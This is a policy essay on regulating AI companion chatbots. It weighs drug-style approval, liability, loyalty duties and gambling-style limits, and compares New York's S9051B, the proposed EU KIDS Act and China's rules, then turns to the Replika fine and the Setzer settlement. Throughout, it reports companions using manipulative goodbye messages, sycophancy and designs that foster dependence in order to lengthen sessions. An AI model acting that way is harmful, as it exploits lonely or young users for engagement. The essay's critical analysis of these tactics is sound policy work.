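Companion chatbots also have no equivalent of the doctor who prescribes a drug and sees the patient again. In the Pew survey, 4% of American adults used chatbots for company, so giving each user one short appointment a year would take roughly ten million appointments. Doctors would also have no agreed diagnosis to guide them. Prescribing chatbots is realistic only for a small group, such as the patients with prolonged grief in Lindemann's proposal.

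Mahari and Pataranutaporn suggest that software could do part of the doctor's job. A companion might become more charming or flirtatious if the user wanted, as long as the user showed no sign of isolation or addiction. The app would have to track users' mental state, and a company that may profit from their attachment would make the decision.

### Updates, mixed uses and speech

A company can change a chatbot overnight without changing its name. In the GPT-4o episode, the company trained a new version and released it, which is more typical than the process Bernstein describes, in which AI systems modify themselves by learning from new data. This helps a regulator, because the company knows about the change in advance. However, if a company updates its model every month and a proper trial takes six months, the results will always be for an old version.

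The FDA already accepts plans in which a medical device company describes future changes and how it will test them, so that the company doesn't need new approval for each one. A similar plan for a companion chatbot could let the company improve speed or translation freely but require new tests before it changed warmth, memory or unprompted messages. However, updates can have unintended effects, as when OpenAI made GPT-4o more sycophantic without meaning to, so every update would need at least a quick automated check. Many apps also run on another company's model, which may change even if the app's maker does nothing.

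People can use the same system as a tool and for companionship. Most people in Britain who sought company or support from AI used general-purpose systems, and regulators are unlikely to make people get approval to use these for tasks like spreadsheets. ARI, an American AI policy group, proposes a setting that would keep the informational uses but stop the chatbot from expressing emotions or making commitments to the user. This is promising for products that children use. But reliance depended more on the topic of conversation than on warmth, so the setting would only reduce the problem.

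Finally, unlike a tablet, a companion affects people through words, so a regulator who approves one partly decides what it may say. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before speech. Bernstein replies that features such as sycophancy are functional and not expressive. Her distinction works for the trigger that sends "I miss you" to people whose use has dropped, but it is harder to apply to the message itself, which affects people because of what it means.

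### When device law already applies

Some chatbots already need the FDA's permission to be sold. Under federal law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The usual evidence of intent is what the company claims about the product. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is therefore a device, while the same chatbot sold as a friend who listens normally isn't. This is why most companion chatbots aren't regulated as devices. The rule also gives companies a reason to avoid making, and perhaps testing, claims that their products improve mental health.

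Bernstein says that regulators could look at impact rather than intent without expanding the FDA's authority. This is hard to reconcile with a statute that depends on intent. She cites a 2013 decision to let stand-alone software count as a medical device, but the software still needed a medical purpose. Congress would probably have to change the statute's definition. It would also have to decide how large an effect on health was enough to justify regulation, because television and dating apps affect health too. A high threshold would miss the gradual loss of attention or judgement that the think tank CFG worries about in *Why we turn to AI systems*.

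The FDA is still working out how to handle generative AI, even in products that are clearly medical. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that uses generative AI. One generative AI product, Limbic's voice agent, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, is in a pilot programme that lets companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. The FDA also says it is preparing guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

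In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. It received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper proposes no change in policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Formal guidance could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For earlier kinds of AI, the FDA issued a discussion paper in 2019 and key guidance only years later.

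The paper's method of assessing risk would not suit companion chatbots well, even if the FDA had power over them. The assessment is based on how independently the software acts and what would happen if someone relied on an incorrect output. That works well for software that could give a wrong dose of insulin. A companion's message such as "Stay a little longer, I like talking to you" is not incorrect, but a thousand such messages might still make someone dependent.

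The argument over scope continues. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) not to treat software as a device if it falls outside the statutory definition. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of companion chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

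### The case against medical control

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues that concern about chatbots is a familiar moral panic. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), she says people worried about television, then video games, then social media, and that lawmakers are now applying flawed social media rules, such as age checks and bans, to a different technology. She accepts that some children have come to serious harm. She supports crisis referrals, better parental controls and more research, but not rules that assume chatbots are addictive.

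Ambrose rejects the word "addiction" for chatbot use as scientifically inaccurate, and she is right that no diagnosis supports it. She also objects to comparisons with tobacco. Research has firmly linked cigarettes to cancer and lung disease, and every brand contains the same dangerous compounds. Chatbots, however, differ from one another, and nobody has shown that they cause harm on that scale.

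Control would also harm the people whom companions help. Ambrose cites a shortage of mental-health professionals that affects more than 122 million Americans, and points out that some young people use chatbots to discuss subjects they don't feel safe raising at home. Delay would harm users too. According to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), which favours stricter control, it takes about seven years to bring a medical device to market and nine for a drug. On the drug timetable, a companion ready for testing when Replika came out in November 2017 would not have reached its first users until November 2026. Some of the thirty students who said Replika had stopped a suicide attempt might have died without it.

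The case is even stronger for adults, whom Ambrose's paper mostly leaves aside. Adults are free to live alone, spend every evening reading romantic novels or stay with partners who bore them, and the state doesn't intervene to protect their social skills. A man of 70 who knows that his companion is software, and prefers it to a bridge club, is not being deceived. Mahari and Pataranutaporn, who want to prepare for addiction to chatbots, concede that whom or what people love is none of the government's business. They also worry that regulation could punish those who most need company.

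These are good reasons not to make every companion wait for approval, but they do not justify leaving the design to the market. Earlier panics were often exaggerated, yet the World Health Organization eventually recognised gaming disorder. Ambrose defends sycophancy by citing the *Science* experiments in which people preferred it, but sycophancy also made them less willing to repair their relationships, so preference is a poor measure of benefit. Freedom is a good reason to let Owen talk until two in the morning, but not to let a company interfere when he has decided to stop.

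### Liability, loyalty and consumer law

The alternatives can be tested on the moment when Owen says goodnight at one in the morning and the app replies that it has something it has never told anyone.

Under product liability, a company pays for injuries that a defective product causes. In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Gordon-Tapiero (2025) prefers this approach because courts can develop standards gradually while users keep the benefits. She would also require companies to warn vulnerable users of known risks. Such lawsuits are already possible in practice, since a federal court in Florida let the Setzer family's design-defect claim against Character.AI go ahead, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

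However, Lawfare points out that users' own behaviour often contributes to harm from AI, which makes it harder to assign blame. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* argues that a legal framework built around faults in physical goods fits AI poorly. A companion chatbot that keeps Owen awake may be doing what its training rewarded, unlike an exploding kettle, which has departed from its design. Owen has also lost only some sleep and a day's pay, too little to justify a lawsuit. Liability is better suited to deaths and serious injuries than to mild harm spread across many people.

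A duty of loyalty would forbid a company from putting its own interests ahead of the user's. Bernstein describes some bills that stop companies from ranking engagement above wellbeing, and others that forbid them from fostering emotional dependence at all. Gerke suggests a fiduciary duty like a doctor's, because the user is vulnerable and the company knows far more than the user does. Ambrose objects that such duties are vague, and that nervous companies would cut off useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality.

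That is a fair objection to a ban on "fostering dependence", since there is no agreed way to measure dependence. A narrower duty of loyalty would be easier to apply. The company would breach it by using the one-in-the-morning message if its own records showed that the message lengthened sessions without making anyone more satisfied. The duty would not affect Ruth's friendly companion.

Consumer-protection law already forbids deceptive and unfair practices, and an agency can enforce it without waiting for an injured customer to sue. In the Brookings webinar, the policy scholar Darrell West called for tougher enforcement of these laws. They work well against false statements, such as a chatbot's claim to be a licensed therapist. But Owen's companion hasn't clearly lied to him about anything that matters. To call the message unfair, the Federal Trade Commission would have to show that it caused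 substantial injury, that users could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that no benefit outweighed it. In the farewell experiment, a hint of this kind held people for an extra 82 seconds, which a court might not consider a substantial injury.

### Tobacco and gambling as models

Tobacco control uses age limits, taxes, warnings and advertising restrictions to get everyone to smoke less. That aim makes little sense for companion chatbots, since many users benefit or come to no harm. Ambrose argues that warnings may do little, because people soon click past them.

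Mahari and Pataranutaporn propose taxing engagement and spending the money on places where people meet, such as parks and art centres. At the invented prices used earlier, an app funded by advertisements earned 5 cents from each hour of chat after computing costs. A tax of 6 cents an hour would turn its $7.50 monthly profit on Owen into a loss of $1.50, but the app would also lose money on Ruth, and the free service might close. If the tax began only after 60 hours a month, it would not apply to Ruth's chats and would still remove the incentive to keep Owen talking. However, it would also apply to the chats of a housebound woman who talked all day and benefited from it.

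Gambling is a closer match because it is a legal pleasure for adults that seriously harms a minority. Regulators license the operators and often require them to check ages and let customers set limits. In Britain, people can also bar themselves from every licensed gambling website through a single service. With something similar, Owen could decide at noon when the app should close that night, and the app could not try to talk him out of it later. Even Ambrose, who rejects the tobacco comparison, accepts that some reward schemes manipulate children into staying longer. The main difference is that losing touch with friends leaves no record like the bank statements that show gambling losses.

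### Which drug controls would transfer

| Drug control | Use for companions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dependence before sale | Yes, in a changed form | Distress during a pause tells a regulator more than how much people like the product |
| Approval before sale | Only for products sold as treatment, and perhaps for those aimed at minors | Most adults face no proven serious harm, and products change too fast |
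| Schedules | No | The risk depends on the user and on features that a company can change |
| Prescriptions | Only for supervised treatment | Companions have too many users, and doctors have no diagnosis to work from |
| Limits on refills | As limits that users set for themselves | Hours alone do not separate harmful use from helpful use |
| Limits on what companies may claim | Yes | A claim to relieve loneliness safely needs evidence, as Purdue's claim about slow release did |
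| Monitoring after sale | Yes | Companies already record use, and trials miss rare harm |
| Recall | Yes, for specific features | An update can remove a feature from every user's app at once |

Monitoring may be the part of medicines regulation that transfers best to chatbots. A drug company often has to wait for doctors to report what happened to their patients, whereas a chatbot company can see the next day whether people are staying on later. Bernstein argues that these companies already collect the data and should have to share it. Regulators would still need surveys to learn about sleep and friendships, which usage records don't show.

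The triplicate prescription forms also show that a rule can work even when regulators have misjudged a drug, as they had with OxyContin. A comparable rule would require every large chatbot company to record each change it tests for its effect on users' engagement, and to give those records to a regulator on request. The rule would be a small burden if companions turned out to be mostly harmless, and if they did not, the regulator would already have the evidence.

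## Writing rules on design, warnings and access

Lawmakers have mostly let companies sell companion chatbots without prior approval. Their rules instead restrict how the chatbots behave, what they tell users and who may use them.

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are compared in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in force include California's SB 243 and a New York law from 2025. New York has since added a stricter law, S9051B, which restricts twelve kinds of feature for users under 18. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

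China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). The European Union had no law specific to AI companions when Negreiro and Anaç (2026) reviewed the subject for the European Parliament's research service in May. The European Commission proposed one, the EU KIDS Act, on 17 September, but it is not yet law.

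### Which products a rule covers

Most of the twelve state laws cover only chatbots that imitate a lasting human relationship. Tobey and colleagues list five broader laws, in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". All the states with these laws except Hawaii exempt chatbots that serve business or other limited purposes.

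China narrowed its definition of humanlike interactive services during drafting. The December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered humanlike services that interact emotionally with people, however briefly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that this could cover only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final rules cover services that "simulate the personality traits, thinking patterns, and communication styles of natural persons", in the translation in IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, and that offer continuous emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, customer service and educational tools that don't involve such interaction. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun treat persistence as the main test (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*).

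The KIDS Act proposal covers both AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) points out that the distinction matters little because the same duties apply to both.

S9051B has the widest scope. The official text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". It exempts customer service, research and technical tools, but only if the chatbot "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A coding assistant that can also discuss a user's bad day is therefore not exempt. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), an employers' objection to an earlier version, argued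 the bill would effectively ban minors from essential online tools.

The British survey evidence supports rules with a wide scope, since people mostly sought company from general assistants. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* similarly argues that age limits that apply only to features built for sexual conversation may miss ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, although people build companions with them.

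But vague duties do more harm when a law's scope is wide. S9051B restricts "personal opinions", so a homework helper that tells a pupil "I think your second paragraph is stronger" might break the law. A drafter would do better to combine a wide scope with precise duties, so that a general assistant could comply and still be useful for homework.

Under a narrow definition, companies also need to know how people use their products. The maker of a general assistant could measure what share of users return for emotional conversations over several weeks. If many do, the company can hardly argue that it doesn't offer continuous emotional interaction.

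### What a chatbot may not do

The KIDS Act proposal would restrict designs according to their likely effect. Article 14(1)(a) would require providers to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Article 14(1)(a) is less strict than her description, because a chatbot could still comfort a child if this was unlikely to create dependence.

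To show compliance, a provider would need evidence about dependence itself, such as a randomised trial that compares versions with and without a feature and includes a pause in access. Counting affectionate phrases would not be enough, because attachment peaked at moderate warmth in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A company that toned down an extremely warm chatbot could therefore make it more attractive.

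The proposal requires a risk assessment before release, when the provider knows least about long-term use. Providers would also have to monitor risks afterwards, but Roeingh notes that micro and small enterprises would be exempt from this duty. That is a serious gap, because public criticism restrains small, obscure apps the least. Roeingh also worries that Article 14 does not expressly cover how companies train their models, though this may matter less because providers would still have to prevent any clingy behaviour that training produces.

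S9051B lists restricted behaviours, so a provider can check compliance mostly by testing what the chatbot writes. The law doesn't prescribe the measurements below.

| Restricted feature for minors | What a provider could measure |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions" | Claims of life or feelings per 100,000 test replies |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | Answers to questions such as "Are you my friend?" |
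| Giving "personal opinions" or making "emotional appeals" | Answers to goodbyes and to requests for its view |
| Using "flattery or sycophancy" | How often it supports a user whom independent readers think is wrong |
| Raising the user's emotions without being asked | Emotional questions that follow messages about something else |
| Using personal information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours before | Whether a fact mentioned on Monday changes Tuesday's replies |
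| Deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | Whether young users can explain what it is after a week |
| Simulating companionship in other ways that the attorney general bans | Whatever the future regulation specifies |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse | Harmful replies to simulated teenagers |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional or adult help | Replies when a simulated teenager considers telling a parent |
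| Optimising engagement in ways that override safety guardrails | Whether safeguards weaken in longer chats or after engagement tests |
| Producing or facilitating sexually explicit material | Sexual replies sent to simulated minors |

The restrictions on claimed feelings, emotional questions and sycophancy cover chatbot behaviour that affected people in experiments by Kirk and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues. But both studies tested adults, so the size of any benefit to teenagers is unknown.

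A list also leaves gaps. The most effective line in the farewell experiment hinted that the chatbot had one more thing to say, without claiming feelings or a relationship. S9051B might not cover this hint, because it is not an "emotional appeal" and the engagement item applies only when safety guardrails give way. The attorney general could close this gap by regulation if the hint counted as simulating companionship.

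China's rules would cover the hint if the user had asked to leave. Article 19, in City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires providers to stop the service promptly when a user asks to exit. They may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. The rule applies to users of any age and is easy to test by counting the messages the chatbot sends after each request to leave.

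Most of the other state laws require "reasonable measures" to protect minors. According to Tobey and colleagues, these include preventing chatbots from offering points or rewards that maximise engagement, and from trying to discourage users from seeking help from adults. A provider can check for such rewards by listing everything users earn and how they earn it. To check for discouragement, it could test how the chatbot replies when a simulated teenager writes that nobody else needs to know about a problem.

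Connecticut goes further by barring companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Users can push almost any language model into bad behaviour with enough effort, so the rule's reach depends largely on how courts interpret "foreseeable". A provider could report how often determined testers elicit these interactions and how many attempts they need.

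The difference between requiring reasonable measures and imposing a flat restriction matters more as the number of replies grows. If 50,000 New York teenagers each received 40 replies a day, and one reply in 100,000 claimed a human feeling, there would be 20 such replies a day. A regulator might accept that rate under a reasonable-measures rule, but S9051B applies to features that produce a restricted output "at any point" in an interaction. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, considers it uncertain whether one unexpected output could make a provider liable. A provider would need about 300,000 test replies without a violation to show that the rate was below one in 100,000.

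### Memory, attachment and crises

Memory is the hardest feature to regulate, because it can deepen an attachment and also help a chatbot recognise that someone is in danger.

Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are We Still Rational Actors?* that memory gives users the sense of a continuing relationship. If a companion asks a girl about yesterday's argument with her sister, she may feel that it knows her and that she would lose this by switching to another. The experimental support is weak, however, because memory changed few outcomes in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial.

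The case for memory in a crisis can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose that 1% of teenage users are in crisis, and that on any evening they are four times as likely as other users to write "I can't do this any more". After one such message, the chance that the writer is in crisis is only about 4%, since many teenagers write this about homework. If she writes it on three evenings and each message counts as separate evidence, the chance rises to about 39%:

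- Odds before any message: 0.01 ÷ 0.99 = 0.0101
- Odds after three messages: 0.0101 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 0.646
- Chance of a crisis: 0.646 ÷ 1.646 = 0.39

A system that starts afresh each evening would calculate 4% every time.

The two main laws on memory resolve this conflict differently. Article 14(1)(b) of the KIDS Act proposal would stop chatbots from using a minor's past conversations by default, except where necessary for safety. Roeingh traces this restriction to the reasoning in Recital 32 that lasting memory lets systems collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns.

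S9051B restricts using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters if the chatbot acquired it "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session". It does not ban storing the information, but it has no safety exception. Brinsa cites a Future of Privacy Forum example in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a sweet containing peanuts. The law might prevent the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn her. S9051B also doesn't define a session, so closing the app for five minutes might start a new one.

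The New York rule is also hard to reconcile with duties in other states. All twelve state companion laws require providers to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a stronger response to repeated or severe signs of crisis. A chatbot can recognise signs repeated on different days only if it keeps some record of them.

The European approach is better, but "necessary for safety" needs limits, or a company could claim that it has to remember everything. A provider could keep a small safety record, separate from the chatbot's ordinary memory, that contains allergies and signs of crisis but not favourite songs or family arguments. A separate program would use this record only to trigger warnings or referrals, so the chatbot could not bring up a user's past despair to make a conversation feel intimate.

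The provider could test both halves of this arrangement by planting information in a conversation. On Monday, a tester posing as a teenager might mention a new boyfriend and a wish to die. On Tuesday, the chatbot should not mention the boyfriend, but it should offer help if the tester makes an ambiguous remark about giving up. The provider would report how often each half failed.

### Warnings and time limits

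All twelve state companion laws require a clear notice that the user is talking to AI. Some require it only at the start, and others also require reminders. New York's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, requires a reminder at least every three hours during continued use. SB 243 sets a similar interval for users the provider knows are minors, and its reminder must also suggest a break. Washington requires providers to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user.

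Article 18 of China's rules requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation the reminder requirement applies to all users.

Notices that users are talking to a machine clearly help people who might otherwise be deceived, such as a young child or someone talking to a realistic voice, but it is less clear that they reduce attachment. 段 and colleagues assert that users who clearly know this are significantly less likely to become dependent, but cite no study. The available evidence suggests otherwise. The grieving users of Soulmate knew their companions were software, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial became more attached to an AI they had knowingly signed up to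 use. Xin and colleagues argue that people can know a chatbot feels nothing and still respond to it as if it cared.

None of these studies tested reminders directly. Knowing that a chatbot isn't human may still make some difference, since in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment loneliness fell further among people who thought their chatbot was human. But those people were also lonelier at the start, which may explain the gap.

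Reminders could also cause distress. The public-health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that telling a lonely person that their confidant is not human may make them feel more alone. This is plausible, especially if the reminder interrupts someone describing suicidal thoughts, but they did not measure this risk. A company could test it by randomly varying the timing and wording of its reminders, then asking users about their mood and attachment weeks later.

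Time reminders reach few people because most companion users keep their sessions short. Someone like Owen would see a two-hour reminder, unless he paused for a few minutes and the company counted his return as a new session. A rule based on total daily use would be harder to avoid.

People who see such reminders may also ignore them. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied 1.6 million sessions on an online slot machine that showed a pop-up after 1,000 consecutive games. A simple message led 0.67% of the gamblers who saw it to stop, and a more personal message led 1.39% to stop, so almost everyone kept playing in both cases. Companion chatbot users might respond more, since they have no losses to win back, but companies should not assume so.

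Compulsory limits can fail too. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues examined about seven billion hours of play and found no evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. Their data did not separate minors from adults, so a fall among minors could have gone unnoticed. A strict limit on a companion chatbot could also end a conversation just as a teenager discloses abuse. The provider should at least finish referring her to human help before closing the chat.

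A provider can prove it complied with these rules by reporting the share of qualifying sessions in which the notice appeared on time. To show that the notices help users, it would have to compare users who receive them with users who don't, and report how many end the session, how they feel and whether they come back an hour later.

### Who may use the product

Governments have been more willing to set a minimum age for social media than for companions. Under the KIDS Act proposal, children under 13 generally could not have accounts on social media and video services that present certain risks. Those aged 13 and 14 could have parent-supervised accounts, and older teenagers could open their own. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that Article 14 contains no equivalent ban for AI companions and relies on parental tools instead. The European Parliament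 had called for a minimum age of 16 for both social media and companions, with access from 13 if a parent consents (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

Galissaire doubts that parents can do what the proposal expects. She describes a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. In the same age group, 16% regularly used AI companions, although most of these services exclude children under 13. Only 32% of parents felt well enough supported to guide their children's use.

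Another weakness of parental tools is that the child who most needs a confidant may be hiding something from a parent. A tool that shows how long the child spends on the app is less intrusive than one that shows what the child wrote. To show that the tools work, and not only that they exist, a provider should measure how many minors' accounts have a linked parent, how many of those parents change a setting, and whether the change affects night-time use.

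Article 14 of China's rules forbids virtual relatives, virtual partners and other virtual intimate relationships for anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other humanlike services. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a mode that has time limits and reality reminders and lets parents block characters, restrict spending and receive safety alerts. The ban would stop a 16-year-old from talking to an imitation of her dead grandmother, even in a single session with a therapist present.

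S9051B lets minors use a chatbot but restricts its features until the provider has determined that the user is an adult. Ticking a box to claim to be an adult isn't enough. Until the state's detailed rules on age checks take effect, a provider must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the provider. The provider must normally delete the information used for the check immediately afterwards.

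In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, James Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media praised the bill's "privacy-protective" checks. The Business Council objected that they were inconsistent with another part of the bill. The final wording defines a "covered minor" as someone the provider actually knows to be a minor, which is in some tension with its requirement that the provider check everyone who wants the restricted features.

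Elsewhere, most state companion laws protect minors only when the provider knows, or has reason to know, their age. Colorado and Georgia also require "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age, though Georgia requires them only where they are proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit content. Estimating age avoids asking everyone for documents but produces mistakes. Suppose an app has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its system catches 95% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would miss 5,000 minors and flag 45,000 adults, who would make up almost a third of everyone flagged. A housebound adult might lose a companion she relies on because the system mistook her writing for a teenager's.

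A provider should report how often its age check mistakes adults for minors and minors for adults, with separate figures for users aged 16 to 20. An average across all ages can look excellent because the system easily recognises pensioners and ten-year-olds. The provider should also record how long wrongly flagged adults wait to regain access.

Restricting features protects most teenagers better than banning them from companion apps. A 15-year-old who loses her companion app can turn to a general assistant, but a rule like New York's would cover the assistant too. A ban is easier to justify for romantic companions, because the possible harm to minors is serious and researchers have shown no benefit that depends on romance.

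### Duties to recognise dependence

China's rules address dependence most directly, and they protect adults as well as minors. Article 8 prohibits excessive catering to users that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A regulator could check compliance with Article 10 by reading the targets a company gives its engineers, such as increasing the number of people who chat after midnight.

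Article 10 also requires providers to be able to warn users about excessive dependence. Under Article 18, a provider that finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction must use a pop-up or something similarly prominent to tell the user that AI generated the conversation. The rules therefore come close to requiring providers to detect dependence, but they do not define dependence or specify how thoroughly a provider must look for it. The required response is also weak, since a dependent user probably already knows that the companion is AI.

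The provider has a stronger duty when someone is in danger. Article 13 requires it to respond to extreme emotions with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly shows an intention to attempt suicide, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Contacting someone could save lives, but the prospect of it could also discourage an adult from mentioning suicidal thoughts. The provider would have to measure missed emergencies and false alarms, preferably with clinicians reviewing a sample of both.

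China's December 2025 draft would have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives. Article 15 of the final rules drops the ban and instead requires guidance on healthy use, prominent warnings about risks and prompt help. A 75-year-old widow can therefore still talk to a simulation of her husband. It is not known whether this is good for her, but the ban would have prevented short farewell conversations as well as open-ended subscriptions. 段 and colleagues report that a separate Chinese draft on digital humans would govern the use of a dead person's likeness.

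The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final rules for unclear definitions and for using a single standard to identify vulnerable people. They propose considering mental condition as well as age, which fits the evidence better, since a depressed man of 35 may be at more risk than a cheerful woman of 80. But a company would have to analyse intimate conversations to judge its users' mental health, and might use the results to sell them something.

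A detector would also make many mistakes. OpenAI's estimate implies that 1,500 in every million weekly users show heightened attachment. If a detector found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and almost 10,000 incorrectly. That error rate might be acceptable if a flag led only to a polite pop-up, but not if it led to a phone call to the user's family.

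A provider could reduce the false alarms by looking for specific behaviour, such as repeatedly setting a bedtime and chatting past it. It could then ask the user privately whether they want help cutting down, and measure how many people say the question was justified. The company would then be able to recognise Owen's difficulty without having to diagnose him.

### One message to a 15-year-old

Suppose Nina, who is 15, tells her companion chatbot at 10 p.m. that she has to finish her homework. It replies, "I missed you today. Can't you stay a bit longer?"

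Under S9051B, this reply would probably be unlawful from January 2027. "I missed you" suggests the chatbot has human emotions and a personal relationship with Nina, and the request to stay is an emotional appeal. It would not matter whether she stayed or became dependent. The company might have a defence if its permitted age check had wrongly identified her as an adult, because it would not have actually known she was a minor. To show compliance, it would need the check's error rate and the number of similar replies in test conversations with minors.

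The KIDS Act proposal would require a judgement about the design as a whole. One message like this may do no harm, but a companion that regularly sent sad messages when Nina left could well be "likely to create emotional dependencies". The provider would have to examine how often this happened, and whether teenagers who received such messages found it harder to stop or saw less of their friends. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), from a group that campaigns on AI risk, supports the proposal but wants independent verification of its protections. Without it, the provider in this case would be judging its own evidence.

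In China, the answer depends partly on the role the chatbot plays. If it acts as Nina's boyfriend or older sister, the provider is not allowed to offer it to her. If it is a permitted study companion, Article 19 would forbid it from trying to keep her in the conversation once she asked to exit. Typing a recognised exit command would count as asking, but mentioning homework might not. The provider should measure how often its system recognises ordinary goodbyes, and how often the chatbot keeps talking after them.

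S9051B would allow the company to send Owen the same message once it had confirmed his age, and the KIDS Act proposal would not apply to him. Only the Chinese rule would require the chatbot to let him end the conversation.

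## Enforcing the rules and defending them in court

So far, authorities and families have acted against chatbot companies mainly under older laws on privacy, dangerous products and unfair business practices. These actions have led to a fine for Replika's maker and settlements with Character.AI, but apparently no court has ruled that a chatbot made anyone dependent.

### Italy's case against Replika

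In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It warned that the app posed risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Because it acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, it had to show only that Luka was handling data unlawfully, not that anyone had become dependent, and anyone who signed up could see that the app didn't check ages.

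The Garante fined Luka on 19 May 2025. Browning (2026), in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, reports that the fine was €5 million, for three main failings. Luka had no proper legal basis for processing the data, its privacy notices did not make clear what it collected or why, and it did not verify ages although it said the app was for adults. The Garante also ordered Luka to give Italian users a new privacy policy and to plan a way for them to report inappropriate content.

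The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so Luka paid at most a quarter of the maximum. Luka could also obey all these orders and keep sending lonely adults messages saying that Replika missed them. The Garante could act quickly because its case, like the triplicate prescription forms, did not depend on estimating how dangerous the product was. But a clearer privacy notice probably does little to reduce users' attachment to the chatbot.

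### What the Setzer settlement left undecided

Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google in October 2024. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why text from a language model should count as speech.

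Conway left open whether AI output is speech, although people often describe her ruling as deciding that it is not. She also accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for complaints about ideas that the characters expressed.

The parties announced a settlement in principle on 7 January 2026, before any final ruling on the merits (Figueroa, 2026, *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*). The companies also settled related suits from families in New York, Texas and Colorado. As a result, no jury decided whether the design contributed to Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to reject. A settlement also keeps a company's internal records from coming out at trial, as Purdue's plea deal did.

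### The suits against OpenAI

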